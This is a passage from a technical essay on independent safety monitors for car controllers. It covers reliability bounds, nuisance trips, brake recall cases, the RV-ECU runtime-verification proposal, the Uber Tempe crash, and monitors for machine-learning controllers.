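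The multiplication is valid only if 1 in 100 is the probability that B is imperfect, which means B is very probably flawless. This is a much stronger claim than saying that B misses 1 failure in 100, because a monitor with that miss rate is definitely flawed.

The result also averages over whether the monitor is perfect or flawed, which nobody knows. Every car of a model carries the same monitor design, so a flaw in one is a flaw in the whole fleet. Over a million demands, the fleet has a 99 in 100 chance of no failures from this cause and a 1 in 100 chance of up to 1,000. The average is 10 failures, but few fleets would see that number. A manufacturer can't expect to spread this risk across its cars the way it can with random hardware faults.

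### The assumptions behind the bound

Littlewood and Rushby leave out random hardware failures, which they consider better understood and small by comparison. They also assume that the two channels share almost nothing and that either can reach the safe state alone.

A monitor is "perfect" if it never fails in a way that causes harm, which is different from matching its written specification. A proof that its program matches the specification is good evidence of perfection, but the specification could be wrong. If a test finds even one failure, the claim of perfection is false, and the developer has to replace the whole channel. The value of p_B expresses an expert's confidence, and no one can check it by counting. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a well-analysed channel, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

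Real assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If the controller fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and the same misunderstanding may have reached the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a separate term, C, for the probability of a flaw common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

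P_A and P_B are now the assessor's best estimates, with any common flaw set aside. A suggested value for C is 1 in 100,000, which is also the limit that British guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults in civil nuclear plants. With the earlier figures, the bound becomes about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If better engineering reduced both P_A and P_B to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000. Further work on the monitor would then barely lower the bound unless the assessor could also justify a lower C.

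Another method, which Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, avoids estimating C. The assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds on failure probability and adds the doubts about them. Someone who is 95 percent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 percent confident of the same for p_B can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. The remaining 15 percent doubt about this very strong claim may not satisfy a regulator.

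### From a shutdown system to a monitor

An antilock controller works continuously and doesn't wait for a demand. For this case Littlewood and Rushby replace the probability of failure on a demand with a rate over time:

rate of missed faults ≤ M + F × P_B

F is the rate at which the controller fails dangerously, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from parts the controller and monitor share, such as sensors. The monitor reduces F by a large factor but does not reduce M.

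The same arithmetic applies to any failure that the monitor has no information about. Rockwell's timer, for example, may work perfectly and still miss a program that misjudges the road. If s is the share of the controller's dangerous failures that the monitor cannot detect, the monitor reduces missed faults by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) × P_B)

| Share of failures the monitor cannot detect | Reduction if P_B is 1 in 100 | Reduction with a perfect monitor |
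|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 times | No missed faults |
| 1% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |

If a tenth of the failures are undetectable to the monitor, perfecting its detection of the rest barely helps. Adding an independent accelerometer that let it detect half of that tenth would nearly double its effect.

### The price of nuisance trips

A missed fault requires both the controller and the monitor to fail, but the monitor alone can cause a nuisance trip at any time during normal operation. The controller may fail only once in a million hours, leaving the monitor one real fault to miss but almost a million hours in which it could trip by mistake.

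Littlewood and Rushby add up the two risks, weighting each by its cost:

risk ≤ c₁ × (rate of missed faults) + c₂ × (rate of nuisance trips)

For missed faults, they accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect. For nuisance trips, they ask for about 1 in a million, unless the trips do little harm or testing has shown that even a flawed monitor would rarely cause them.

A controller might fail dangerously once in a million hours, with a monitor that catches nearly every failure but trips needlessly once in 10,000 hours. There would then be about 100 needless trips for every real one. If a wrongful brake release does 1,000 times as much harm as driving home without antilock brakes, the monitor still prevents about ten times as much harm as it causes. If a wrongful release does only 50 times as much harm, the car would be safer without the monitor.

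This calculation leaves out how drivers react. When 99 percent of warnings are false, people stop paying attention to the lamp, and the American truckers of the 1970s disconnected theirs. Some drivers will then ignore a real fault, which further reduces the monitor's benefit.

Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents that show how designers can get this balance wrong. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers and used the one that appeared healthier, but a fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored that unit unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings.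 If so, a measure against nuisance trips caused a missed fault. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

In the other incident, a monitor rejected correct data. In May 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from repeated stalls when the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. The monitor treated any roll rate above that as impossible and took the readings as evidence that a data link had failed. It triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays during the recovery.

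The monitor on the A300 did what its designers had specified, so proving it correct would not have helped. They had chosen a poor sign of the fault and made the monitor respond to it in a harmful way. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. For the A300, they conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution.

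An antilock monitor's response does little harm, so more nuisance trips are acceptable than on either aircraft. A plausibility check on wheel speeds can still reject valid readings, as the A300's check did, if the readings show a car doing something the check's designers never saw.

### What recall records show

There is no public count of how often antilock monitors act. Recall notices show the failures that manufacturers had to correct, and Ellims reviewed the British ones. He links 130 of the 12,321 records, which go back to 1992, to electronic brake functions and sorts them by probable cause. These functions include stability control, traction control and automatic emergency braking as well as antilock brakes. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the monitors described earlier, not part of his count.

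| Probable cause | Records | Could a monitor of electrical signals detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 32 | Only if the error produces abnormal signals, such as a valve held open too long |
| Hydraulics | 26 | Not without a pressure reading |
| Mechanical parts | 21 | Rarely |
| Electronic hardware | 14 | Often |
| Sensors | 13 | Only if the reading is implausible |
| Wiring | 12 | Breaks and shorts usually, believable signals not |
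| Water | 10 | Depends on what the water damages |

The categories add up to 128, so two records have no stated cause. Software is the largest group, at a quarter of the total, but hydraulic and mechanical faults together make up more than a third. In one of the notices, fragments of resin could break off and get stuck inside the antilock unit, a fault much like the dirt-jammed valve that all three patented monitors would miss. In another, the factory may have connected the wheel-speed wires to the wrong wheels. Each signal would then be normal, but the controller could release the wrong brake.

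The count is a rough guide. Ellims warns that a single defect can appear once for each model it affects, and that some notices seem to be missing from the database. He classed a recall as software if the remedy was a software update, although an update can also work around weak hardware. The records count recalls rather than cars, failures or crashes, so one entry may cover a few dozen trucks or a million cars. They also contain little evidence about successful monitors, because a fault that ends with a warning lamp and working base brakes is less likely to lead to a recall.

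The detailed papers behind individual recalls are more useful for judging what a monitor could have done.

### Rust on General Motors' wheel sensors

On 29 August 2005 General Motors told the US road-safety regulator that it would recall pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles from model years 1999 to 2002. GM's *Front Wheel Speed Sensor Corrosion* (2008), a bulletin for its dealers, explains that rust could form between the front wheel bearing and the speed sensor mounted on it. If the driver braked at 3.7 to 10 mph (6 to 16 km/h), the antilock function might then activate when no wheel was locking. The bulletin warns, "If this condition occurred where stopping distance is limited, a crash could occur."

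Documents differ on the size of the recall. A summary of the regulator's investigation, reproduced in *Service Brakes, Hydraulic*, gives about 804,000 vehicles in 14 states that salt their roads in winter. The recall entry of the same title gives 1,353,718 vehicles and lists 20 states and the District of Columbia, the same area as the 2008 bulletin. That bulletin also added 47,276 vehicles that had since moved there.

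The fault can be dangerous even at low speed. A truck braking from 10 mph at 8 metres per second squared stops in 1.25 metres. If the brakes release fully for half a second, it needs about 3.5 metres, and could hit a pedestrian or garage wall it would otherwise have stopped short of.

The likely cause is a weak signal, because rust can push the sensor away from the part it reads. GM's repair supports this explanation. Mechanics clean off the rust, treat the surface, and check that the sensor gives at least 350 millivolts when the wheel turns about once a second. If the signal drops out while the truck is rolling slowly, the antilock program receives the same input as it would from a locked wheel.

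None of the patented monitors would reliably have caught this. The program was running correctly, so it would have pulsed the valve normally and kept resetting Rockwell's timer. Two computers would have agreed because both would have received the same false reading. A stop from 10 mph lasts about half a second, so it would have ended well before WABCO's 2.5-second limit.

A plausibility check that compared the four wheels had a better chance of catching the fault, because it could detect a missing signal before the driver needed to stop. A strict check would cause nuisance trips, however, because the inner wheels turn more slowly in tight turns and some sensors' signals are naturally weak at walking pace. Even a correct trip would disable the antilock function at every speed, in the states with the iciest roads, to prevent a fault that occurs only below 10 mph. A monitor that blocked releases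 only at low speed would suit the hazard better, provided that the truck's own speed estimate was sound.

GM had a similar problem a year earlier in 65,439 passenger vehicles. According to *Gm/abs module*, an erratic signal from a rear wheel could make the control unit overestimate the speed. It would then start the antilock function needlessly, or prolong it, as the car slowed to about 3 mph. This could lengthen a stop by up to about 11 feet (3.4 metres). A second, independent speed measurement would have been the most direct check on this kind of overestimate.

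### Fires in Hyundai and Kia antilock modules

In September 2023 Hyundai recalled 1,642,551 vehicles in the United States because their antilock modules could catch fire. Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-651* (2023) covers 13 models from 2010 to 2015 and estimates that 1 percent, or about 16,000 vehicles, have the defect. *Hyundai Motor America*, a later record, gives a total of 1,649,478. Kia, which uses modules from the same supplier, Mando, issued a recall at the same time. *Mando America Corporation* gives 3,372,743 units for the two recalls, leaving about 1.73 million for Kia.

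Hyundai blames a rubber sealing ring on the shaft of the module's motor. Some versions of the material could change over time, partly because of moisture, dirt or dissolved metal in the brake fluid. Fluid could then leak inside the module onto the controller's circuit board and cause a short circuit, which could start a fire while the car was being driven or parked. Hyundai told owners they could keep driving but should park outside, away from buildings, until the repair.

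The cause is less certain than Hyundai's report suggests. Mando's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-073* states that the supplier "has not identified a defect" and that it filed the report to identify the manufacturers that had received its modules. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an audit of 16 recalls by the two carmakers between 2016 and 2023, covering 6,383,145 vehicles. It noted that the recall reports described the defect and the remedy differently for the same or similar Mando equipment.

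The monitors described so far check whether the controller is giving dangerous commands to the brakes. A fire can start without any command, so the calculations of missed faults and nuisance trips don't include fires. A monitor chip inside the module wouldn't help if it sat on the board the fluid was damaging, and it would normally be in sleep mode while the car was parked. Even if it worked and opened the enable switch, that would cut power to the valves but not to the board. Hyundai lists an antilock warning lamp among the possible signs, so the module may detect some of these faults, but a lamp doesn't help the owner of a parked car. Extra monitoring circuits in the same box would also add parts that could short.

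Hyundai's remedy was to replace the module's fuse with a lower-rated one. A fuse is a very simple monitor that carries the module's current and melts when the current gets too high. It needs no software, doesn't depend on the module's circuit board, and works whether or not the car is on. When it blows, the driver loses the electronic functions but keeps the base brakes. Its rating involves the same trade-off as any other limit, because the fuse has to let through the current the pump motor needs in a hard antilock stop but cut off a short circuit. The new fuse reduces the current available to start a fire, but the fluid can still leak.

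### When the fallback is missing

All of these calculations assume that a trip does little harm because the driver still has the base brakes. That assumption did not hold for the vehicles in one of the British notices that Ellims reproduces. The factory had not correctly filled the modulator of the antilock and stability system with hydraulic fluid, so the driver could unexpectedly lose braking performance. The manufacturer replaced the modulator and its control unit.

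The base brakes work through the modulator, so any air left in it compresses when the driver presses the pedal, and less pressure reaches the brakes. Even if a monitor cut off the controller at the right moment, the driver would still have weak brakes. In the formula for risk, c₂ is then no longer small, and it is dangerous whenever the monitor trips and hands the car over to these brakes.

This could happen without a malfunction in the controller or the monitor, and neither would necessarily detect it. To find the problem, a system would have to check the base brakes themselves, for example by comparing how far the driver presses the pedal with the resulting brake pressure or with how quickly the car slows. It can do this during ordinary stops, well before a controller fault leaves the car with only its base brakes.

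## Who should build and control the monitor?

The reliability formulas take the monitor as given. In practice, the company whose controller is being monitored usually chooses the monitor's limits, pays for it and decides whether anyone may switch it off.

### Two meanings of independence

A monitor is technically independent if it passes the separation test. It is organisationally independent if the people who design it, set its limits and decide when it runs do not answer to the people who make the controller. Antilock monitors usually have only technical independence. Kramer and colleagues designed both of Rockwell's processors, and the WABCO Westinghouse and Bosch patents each describe one company's controller and safety circuits.

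A monitor can miss a failure even when another company writes its code. Toyota's monitor chip ran code from a supplier, Denso, but by Barr's account it did not detect the dead task.

Organisations that depend on critical software often pay for "independent verification and validation" by a separate group. NASA's software handbook divides the group's independence into technical, managerial and cost layers, which roughly means that it does its own analysis, has its own bosses and controls its own money. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut this checking when they ought to extend it. The controller's project manager would be under the same pressure to cut work on the monitor if they controlled its budget.

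Several arrangements are possible between one team doing everything and a public authority taking charge. The table includes RV-ECU, a monitoring unit proposed in 2016, and Uber's test cars, one of which killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both cases are described below.

| Who is responsible for the monitor | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller's own team | Rockwell's two processors | Knows what every signal means | Can build the same misunderstanding into both |
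| Another team in the same firm | Uber's safety department after the crash, which oversees testing | Can object to the developers' plans | Shares their top management and budget |
| A component supplier | Denso's code on Toyota's monitor chip | Knows the hardware | The carmaker may never examine the monitor |
| An outside company | RV-ECU | Does not depend on the controller's schedule | Needs access that the carmaker can refuse |
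| A public authority | A state-run database of safety rules, suggested for RV-ECU | One set of rules for every maker | Far from the signals and slow to change |

Hiring an outside company to build the monitor gives only limited protection against shared mistakes, since Knight and Leveson found that programs written at opposite ends of the country could fail on the same inputs. The stronger argument for an outside company is that a team responsible for the controller's success has a standing reason to loosen the monitor's limits, because nuisance trips annoy customers and delay projects, while missed faults are rare.

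### A monitoring unit on the car's network

*RV-ECU* (Daian, Manja and colleagues, 2016) makes the most detailed case for an outside monitor in a car. It comes from Runtime Verification, a company that grew out of research at the University of Illinois. Modern cars contain 70 to 100 control units that exchange messages over a shared network, the CAN bus. RV-ECU proposes checking those messages against written safety rules while the car is running and stopping any that break a rule.

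The same engineers at a supplier write both the code that does a control unit's job and the code that keeps it safe, and they mix the two together. Daian and colleagues want to separate the safety checks from the rest of the code, so that one group writes the functions and another writes the safety rules. The rules would then be short enough for carmakers, suppliers and regulators to share, and would not depend on how any particular unit works inside.

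"Outside" needs qualifying here, because the paper's co-authors include staff of Toyota's research centre and Denso, and both companies helped fund the work. Toyota's centre also pursued the idea itself. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, by Watanabe, Kang and colleagues, proposes monitors that detect when a car enters an unsafe state, because full verification does not scale to a modern car.

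The worked example is the powered rear door of a minivan. In plain English, the motor must not open the door unless the driver has unlocked it from the car's main controls and nobody has locked it since. An engineer translates this by hand into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

always: open → no lock since the last unlock

A compiler turns the formula into monitoring code. For this rule the code needs to remember only one thing:

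1. When an "unlock" message passes, it records that the door is unlocked.
2. When a "lock" message passes, it records that the door is locked.
3. When an "open" message passes, it checks the record. If the door is locked, the message breaks the rule and the code runs a recovery action that the engineer has attached, in this case closing the door.

The same three steps cover a passenger who presses the button by mistake, a faulty control unit that sends a stray message, and an attacker who forges one. The compiler also produces a mathematical proof that the code implements the rule, and other companies' software can check that proof. The rule itself can still be wrong. For example, the door rule does not include speed, so if a driver unlocks the doors at a kerb and drives off without locking them again, the rule allows the rear door to open on a motorway. The door rule also does not authenticate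 messages, so an attacker who can forge an "open" message can forge an "unlock" message first. Daian and colleagues say that RV-ECU could add authentication.

### What it could block

RV-ECU has two kinds of monitor. A global monitor runs on its own control unit and observes all the traffic, while a local monitor is generated code inside an existing unit, such as the one for power steering. Because the network broadcasts every message to every unit, a global monitor by itself cannot recall a message that the door motor has already received. It can only send a correction afterwards. Only a monitor in the sending or receiving unit can block a message before it takes effect.

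In the full design, every control unit has a local monitor, and no hand-written code can put a message on the network without approval. Runtime Verification's *RV ECU Vision*, a set of slides, describes a first version in which the local monitors only ask the central unit for permission. This keeps them simple, but somebody has to decide what happens when the central unit does not answer. Blocking every message in that case would be safe for a door but could be dangerous for a request to brake.

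In a modest demonstration, Daian and colleagues loaded the door rule onto a development board and connected the board to the network that runs the doors and locks of a 2012 Honda Odyssey, through the lock control unit on the driver's side. They report no measurements of how quickly the system reacted or how often it intervened wrongly. The system did not yet handle rules with deadlines. They say they could not develop that part because they had no access to the carmakers' proprietary specifications.

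Access to signals is a harder problem for an antilock monitor, which mostly checks deadlines. The command to open a release valve goes from the processor to a drive circuit in the same unit and never appears on the network, so a global monitor would have no message to check when the brakes released. It could check requests that other units send to the brakes, such as those from adaptive cruise control. To catch a wrongful antilock release, RV-ECU would need a local monitor inside the antilock unit. If that monitor shared the main processor, a processor fault could disable it. Daian and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot protect against hardware faults and recommend conventional fault detection for those.

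An outside company could still build a monitor for antilock brakes if the maker gave it access to the right wires. Rockwell's monitor needs only a status pulse, a reading of the valve current and control of the enable switch, and none of these reveals how the antilock program works. But this monitor would miss the same faults as Rockwell's. To judge whether a brake release was justified, it would need wheel speeds and some independent measure of the car's motion, and the maker would have to explain which long releases are legitimate, which is much of the knowledge it wants to protect.

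### Could new rules replace recalls?

RV-ECU's makers also claim that it could reduce the number and cost of recalls. When a defect appears, the manufacturer would send the cars a new rule that blocks the dangerous behaviour, without changing the faulty program. Because the rule is small and separate from that program, it should be cheaper to test and distribute than new software for the whole control unit, which at the time usually required a visit to a dealer.

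Daian and colleagues' case study is the Jeep Cherokee that two security researchers took over remotely in 2015. The researchers got in through the car's mobile data connection, installed altered firmware and then sent commands to the brakes, the transmission and, when the car was in reverse, the steering. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars. Daian and colleagues propose two rules that would have helped. One allows firmware updates only from the dashboard, and the other forbids a shift into neutral above a set speed unless the brake is engaged.

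The first rule looks weaker than they suggest. The attackers say they replaced the firmware to gain the ability to write to the network, so a monitor on the network would have had no message to stop. A local monitor in the unit they attacked might have stopped them, if they could not replace it along with the rest of the firmware.

The second rule is more convincing, because the transmission's own unit could reject the forged command however the attacker had got in. But a driver sliding on ice might choose neutral to avoid braking, and the rule would block that too, which its authors may not want. Daian and colleagues concede that a wrong rule could block a message the car needs. They answer that informal rules in existing code can be wrong in the same way, and that writing them out makes errors easier to find in testing.

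Rules could replace roughly a quarter of brake recalls, since software was the probable cause of about that share of the British brake recalls that Ellims counted. A rule would do nothing for the leaking seals in Hyundai's antilock modules, but it might help with the rust on General Motors' wheel sensors by forbidding antilock releases at low speed until a mechanic had cleaned the sensors. A quarter is probably too high for a monitor that sees only network traffic.

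The savings have also shrunk since 2016, because many newer cars can receive ordinary software updates wirelessly. A new rule would still be quicker to test than a new program, if the manufacturer trusts the rule to have no side effects. But it might still require a recall, since Ellims's records include recalls whose only remedy was a software update.

### Two parties with a hand on the brakes

A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when one company's software drives a car with another company's protection system. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had equipped with experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

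Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the category changed, so it could not predict that she was crossing. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber had programmed it to wait one more second before braking because the company feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

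The car was then travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from her. Police measurements put the braking available on that road at 0.92 g, or 9 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of

19.3² / (2 × 9) = 21 metres

Uber limited its software to braking at 7 metres per second squared, at which the car needed 27 metres to stop. The software could not avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before the collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). Brakes take a moment to build up force, so braking hard 1.2 seconds before the collision might not have avoided her, but it would have made the impact much slower.

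Uber's main safeguard was the person in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

The Volvo XC90 also came with a safeguard that Uber had not built, an automatic emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and cyclists. It was active when a person drove and switched off automatically when Uber's software took over. Volvo had made this switch-off possible, and both companies gave the same reasons for it. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands.

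Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The impact speeds are also hard to reconcile with the limits that the NTSB gives for the system, which could take at most 28 mph off the car's speed for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, so a car going 43 mph would still be moving at 13 mph or more.

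Better evidence comes from outside Volvo. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a significantly lower speed. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without replacing its full capabilities had removed a layer of protection, but it did not claim that the system would certainly have saved her.

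Volvo's system was a monitor only in a loose sense, because it watched the road and not Uber's software. It would have braked for a pedestrian whom Uber's software had misjudged, using its own sensors and software that Uber had not written. But it failed the separation test, because starting Uber's controller switched it off.

Both technical objections proved solvable. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it left Volvo's system on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system takes priority when both order emergency braking. The resumed tests ran at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so they show only that the systems can work together under easy conditions.

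Priority between commands is simple for an antilock monitor, because it can only cut the current and its cut always overrides other commands. Emergency braking is harder, because an unnecessary stop can cause a crash. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed sudden braking. Always applying the harder braking command would have protected the woman in Tempe, but any false alarm in either system would also brake the car.

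### Blame, updates and attacks

Of these difficulties, liability has the least evidence. Daian and colleagues do not discuss who would pay if an RV-ECU rule blocked a message the car needed. When a monitor misses a fault, the controller has failed too, so each company can blame the other, but a nuisance trip is the monitor's failure alone. An outside company therefore takes on a risk that its product creates, and may set loose limits to protect itself, which weakens the argument from incentives. The Oklahoma jury found against Toyota although a supplier had written the monitor's code, but one verdict is little guide to how other cases would be decided. Firms can disagree even about a single part, as Hyundai and its supplier Mando did over the modules that caught fire.

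A record of each intervention and the signals that led to it would make such disputes easier to settle. The car in the Oklahoma case kept no such record. If only the controller's maker has the record, the outside company will have trouble proving its case, so both companies need a copy.

Updates raise a different problem, because the outside company may not know that the software it monitors has changed. Rules about behaviour are more likely to stay valid after an update than rules about code. The limit on how long a valve may stay open applies to version 12 of the program as well as version 1. A rule about network messages is less robust. If an update gives a message a new number, the rule could still be checking for the old one, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

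European law has for years required that any change to the software of a taximeter or similar measuring instrument leave evidence, such as a broken seal or a permanent log entry. One method is to compare the program's cryptographic fingerprint with a stored one, since altering even a single bit changes the fingerprint. This doesn't show whether the change matters, so a program that learns in use would need constant reassessment.

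*Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules* (Esche, Ho and colleagues), a paper from Germany's national metrology institute, proposes an alternative for cases where the inspector cannot see a model's code or internal settings. A second model observes the first one's inputs and outputs and learns to predict its answers. If the predictions' accuracy falls by more than a set amount (3 percent in the experiments), the system sends a compliance warning to everyone concerned. The weakness is that the second model could drift along with the first if the drift is slow enough, because it learns from the first one's answers, right or wrong, and keeps learning as long as the two mostly agree.

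A monitor that accepts updates can itself be attacked. Runtime Verification's product page, *RV-ECU*, lists the ability to change the rules on a running system as a feature, and an attacker who gained that ability could make the car block its own brake requests. The proofs would not help, because they would show only that the code correctly implements the malicious rule. The Jeep attackers succeeded partly because the car accepted firmware without checking who had signed it. Rules would need to be signed, preferably by both the carmaker and the monitor's supplier, so that an attacker would have to steal two keys.

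Limiting what the monitor can do helps even if the signatures fail. An attacker who takes over Rockwell's monitor can switch off the antilock function or keep the enable switch closed, but cannot release a brake. An attacker who takes over RV-ECU's global monitor could block or modify messages across the whole car. That monitor's access to messages across the whole car lets it catch more faults but also makes it a more valuable target, and Daian and colleagues do not analyse attacks on it. For brakes, this favours many small monitors over one powerful one, even though they would miss faults that show up only when several units are compared.

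### Monitors and auditors

An auditor examines a system and reports on it, but cannot intervene while the system is running. Esche's second model is closer to an auditor than to a monitor, because it warns people and leaves the first model running. A warning is enough when a taximeter overcharges by a few cents, but even an accurate report of a stuck brake valve is too late if it arrives after 250 milliseconds.

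Uber could audit the operators of its self-driving test cars because a camera faced the driver's seat and supervisors could review the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used the recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken its rule on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and also notifies a supervisor. The chime can warn an operator in time to prevent a crash, which a later review of recordings could not do.

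Unlike a monitor, an auditor can take months, read the whole design and question the requirements. Barr's team worked out what Toyota's monitor chip would miss, which no circuit in the car could have detected. The NTSB looked beyond the braking software to Uber's staffing and management. By then Uber had set up a safety department and made its operational safety and training teams independent of the developers. These changes created organisational independence, but only the limited kind possible within one firm.

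But an investigator's findings are not binding. Safety reports from companies that test self-driving cars were voluntary, so the NTSB asked the road-safety regulator to require and evaluate them. The regulator replied in a letter dated 6 March 2020, almost two years after the crash (NHTSA, 2020). The NTSB also asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test and submit a crash-prevention plan for a group of experts to review.

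An application of this kind would have been useful in Tempe because both Volvo and Uber knew that the emergency braking was off. A reviewer could have learned this before the first test drive by asking which of the car's protections stop working when the new software takes over. The reviewer would have needed only the authority to refuse a permit, not access to Uber's code or a connection to the brakes. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, so the state had the power to stop it but no process for determining when it should.

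## Does the design work for controllers built with machine learning?

An antilock program consists of written rules, so an engineer can find the line of code that opens a release valve and check it against a requirement. To build a controller with machine learning, developers instead show examples to a neural network, which is a large set of simple calculations linked by adjustable numbers called weights. A training program changes the weights until the outputs are good enough. The finished network may contain billions of weights, and an inspector cannot match any of them to a requirement.

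Testing cannot fill this gap at the failure rates that matter, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. A small conventional monitor seems to avoid the problem. If it can stop every dangerous command, nobody has to verify the network, and the safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback. The proof behind the Simplex architecture also holds for any controller, learned or not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour this approach because they think engineers cannot yet understand a learned component well enough to show that it is free of faults. They contrast it with efforts to make the network itself trustworthy through careful training and testing.

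Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out two conditions for the argument in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl. Engineers must be able to describe a region of operation that is both safe and useful, in terms that are easier to verify than the network. The monitor must also detect when the system leaves that region and trigger a recovery. How hard this is depends mostly on what the monitor has to measure.

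### A learned gauge for a car battery

An electric car has to estimate how full its battery is because no sensor measures this directly, just as no sensor in an antilock system measures the car's speed. The traditional method adds up the current flowing in and out, reads the battery's voltage at rest and applies a model of its chemistry. A neural network can instead estimate the charge from voltage, current and temperature.

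Underestimating the battery's charge is the dangerous error, because the car may keep charging a full battery. The battery can then overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, in which a cell generates heat faster than it can lose it. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) propose a conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. They give no thresholds, but a typical lithium-ion cell has a charging limit of about 4.2 volts. A monitor can stop charging at that limit whatever charge the network estimates. A parked car that stops charging is safe, so this fallback is about as good as the base brakes.

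The monitor does not cover every error. Suppose the network reports 50 percent charge when only 20 percent is left. The voltage and temperature are normal, so the monitor does nothing, and the car may run out of charge on a motorway. Skoglund and colleagues reviewed the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262 and found several that the network must still at least partly address. The estimate could stick at a believable value, swing up and down, or always be a little too high or too low. The researchers conclude that unless the monitor can handle every failure of the network, the network must meet some of the safety requirements itself. ISO 26262 then applies to the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, applies to the network.

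The team tested how faulty inputs affect an existing network that makes each estimate from 300 successive readings. They held a single bit of the voltage, current or temperature signal at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. They did this for 62 of the 64 bits in each number. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimates. Holding a bit at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the voltage or current readings, but these temperature faults changed the estimates least, so the size of an input error is a poor guide to its effect.

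Some faults also stayed hidden for part of the discharge. Holding one voltage bit at 1 made no difference until the charge fell below about 44 percent, because the bit was already 1 at higher charges. A car with this fault could pass a check at full charge and give wrong estimates later the same day.

These tests show why the network needs a monitor, but Skoglund and colleagues leave testing the monitor to future work. The network was also trained only on discharge cycles, whereas overcharging happens during charging. Another weakness is that the network and the monitor both use the voltage. If one sensor supplies both, a reading stuck too low could make the network underestimate the charge and the monitor treat a full cell as safe to charge. The only protection left would be the temperature reading, which rises only once the battery has begun to heat up.

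### A monitor that needs its own view of the road

A monitor can't use a voltage limit to judge whether a self-driving car's commands are dangerous, because the same steering command is safe on an empty road and deadly with a cyclist alongside. The monitor needs information about what is on the road.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the controller into two parts. The perception part turns sensor data into a model of the car's surroundings, such as where the other vehicles and pedestrians are. The action part uses this model to choose a path. Conventional software can check the path, because the physics of braking and steering is well understood. However, if the perception part misses a pedestrian, she is missing from the model, and the check will approve a path that runs through her. The check therefore doesn't protect against errors in perception, where designers most often use machine learning.

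Running a second copy of an unverified controller does not solve the problem. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, point out that the copy is also unverified and that duplicate controllers are prone to common-cause failures and unresolved disagreements. They propose running a simpler "safety supervisor" alongside the main controller. One of its loops detects critical errors and switches control, and the other drives the car to safety.

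The supervisor has to be able to drive because stopping on the spot may be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. It therefore has to track the traffic, choose a path and follow it, whereas Rockwell's monitor only had to open a switch.

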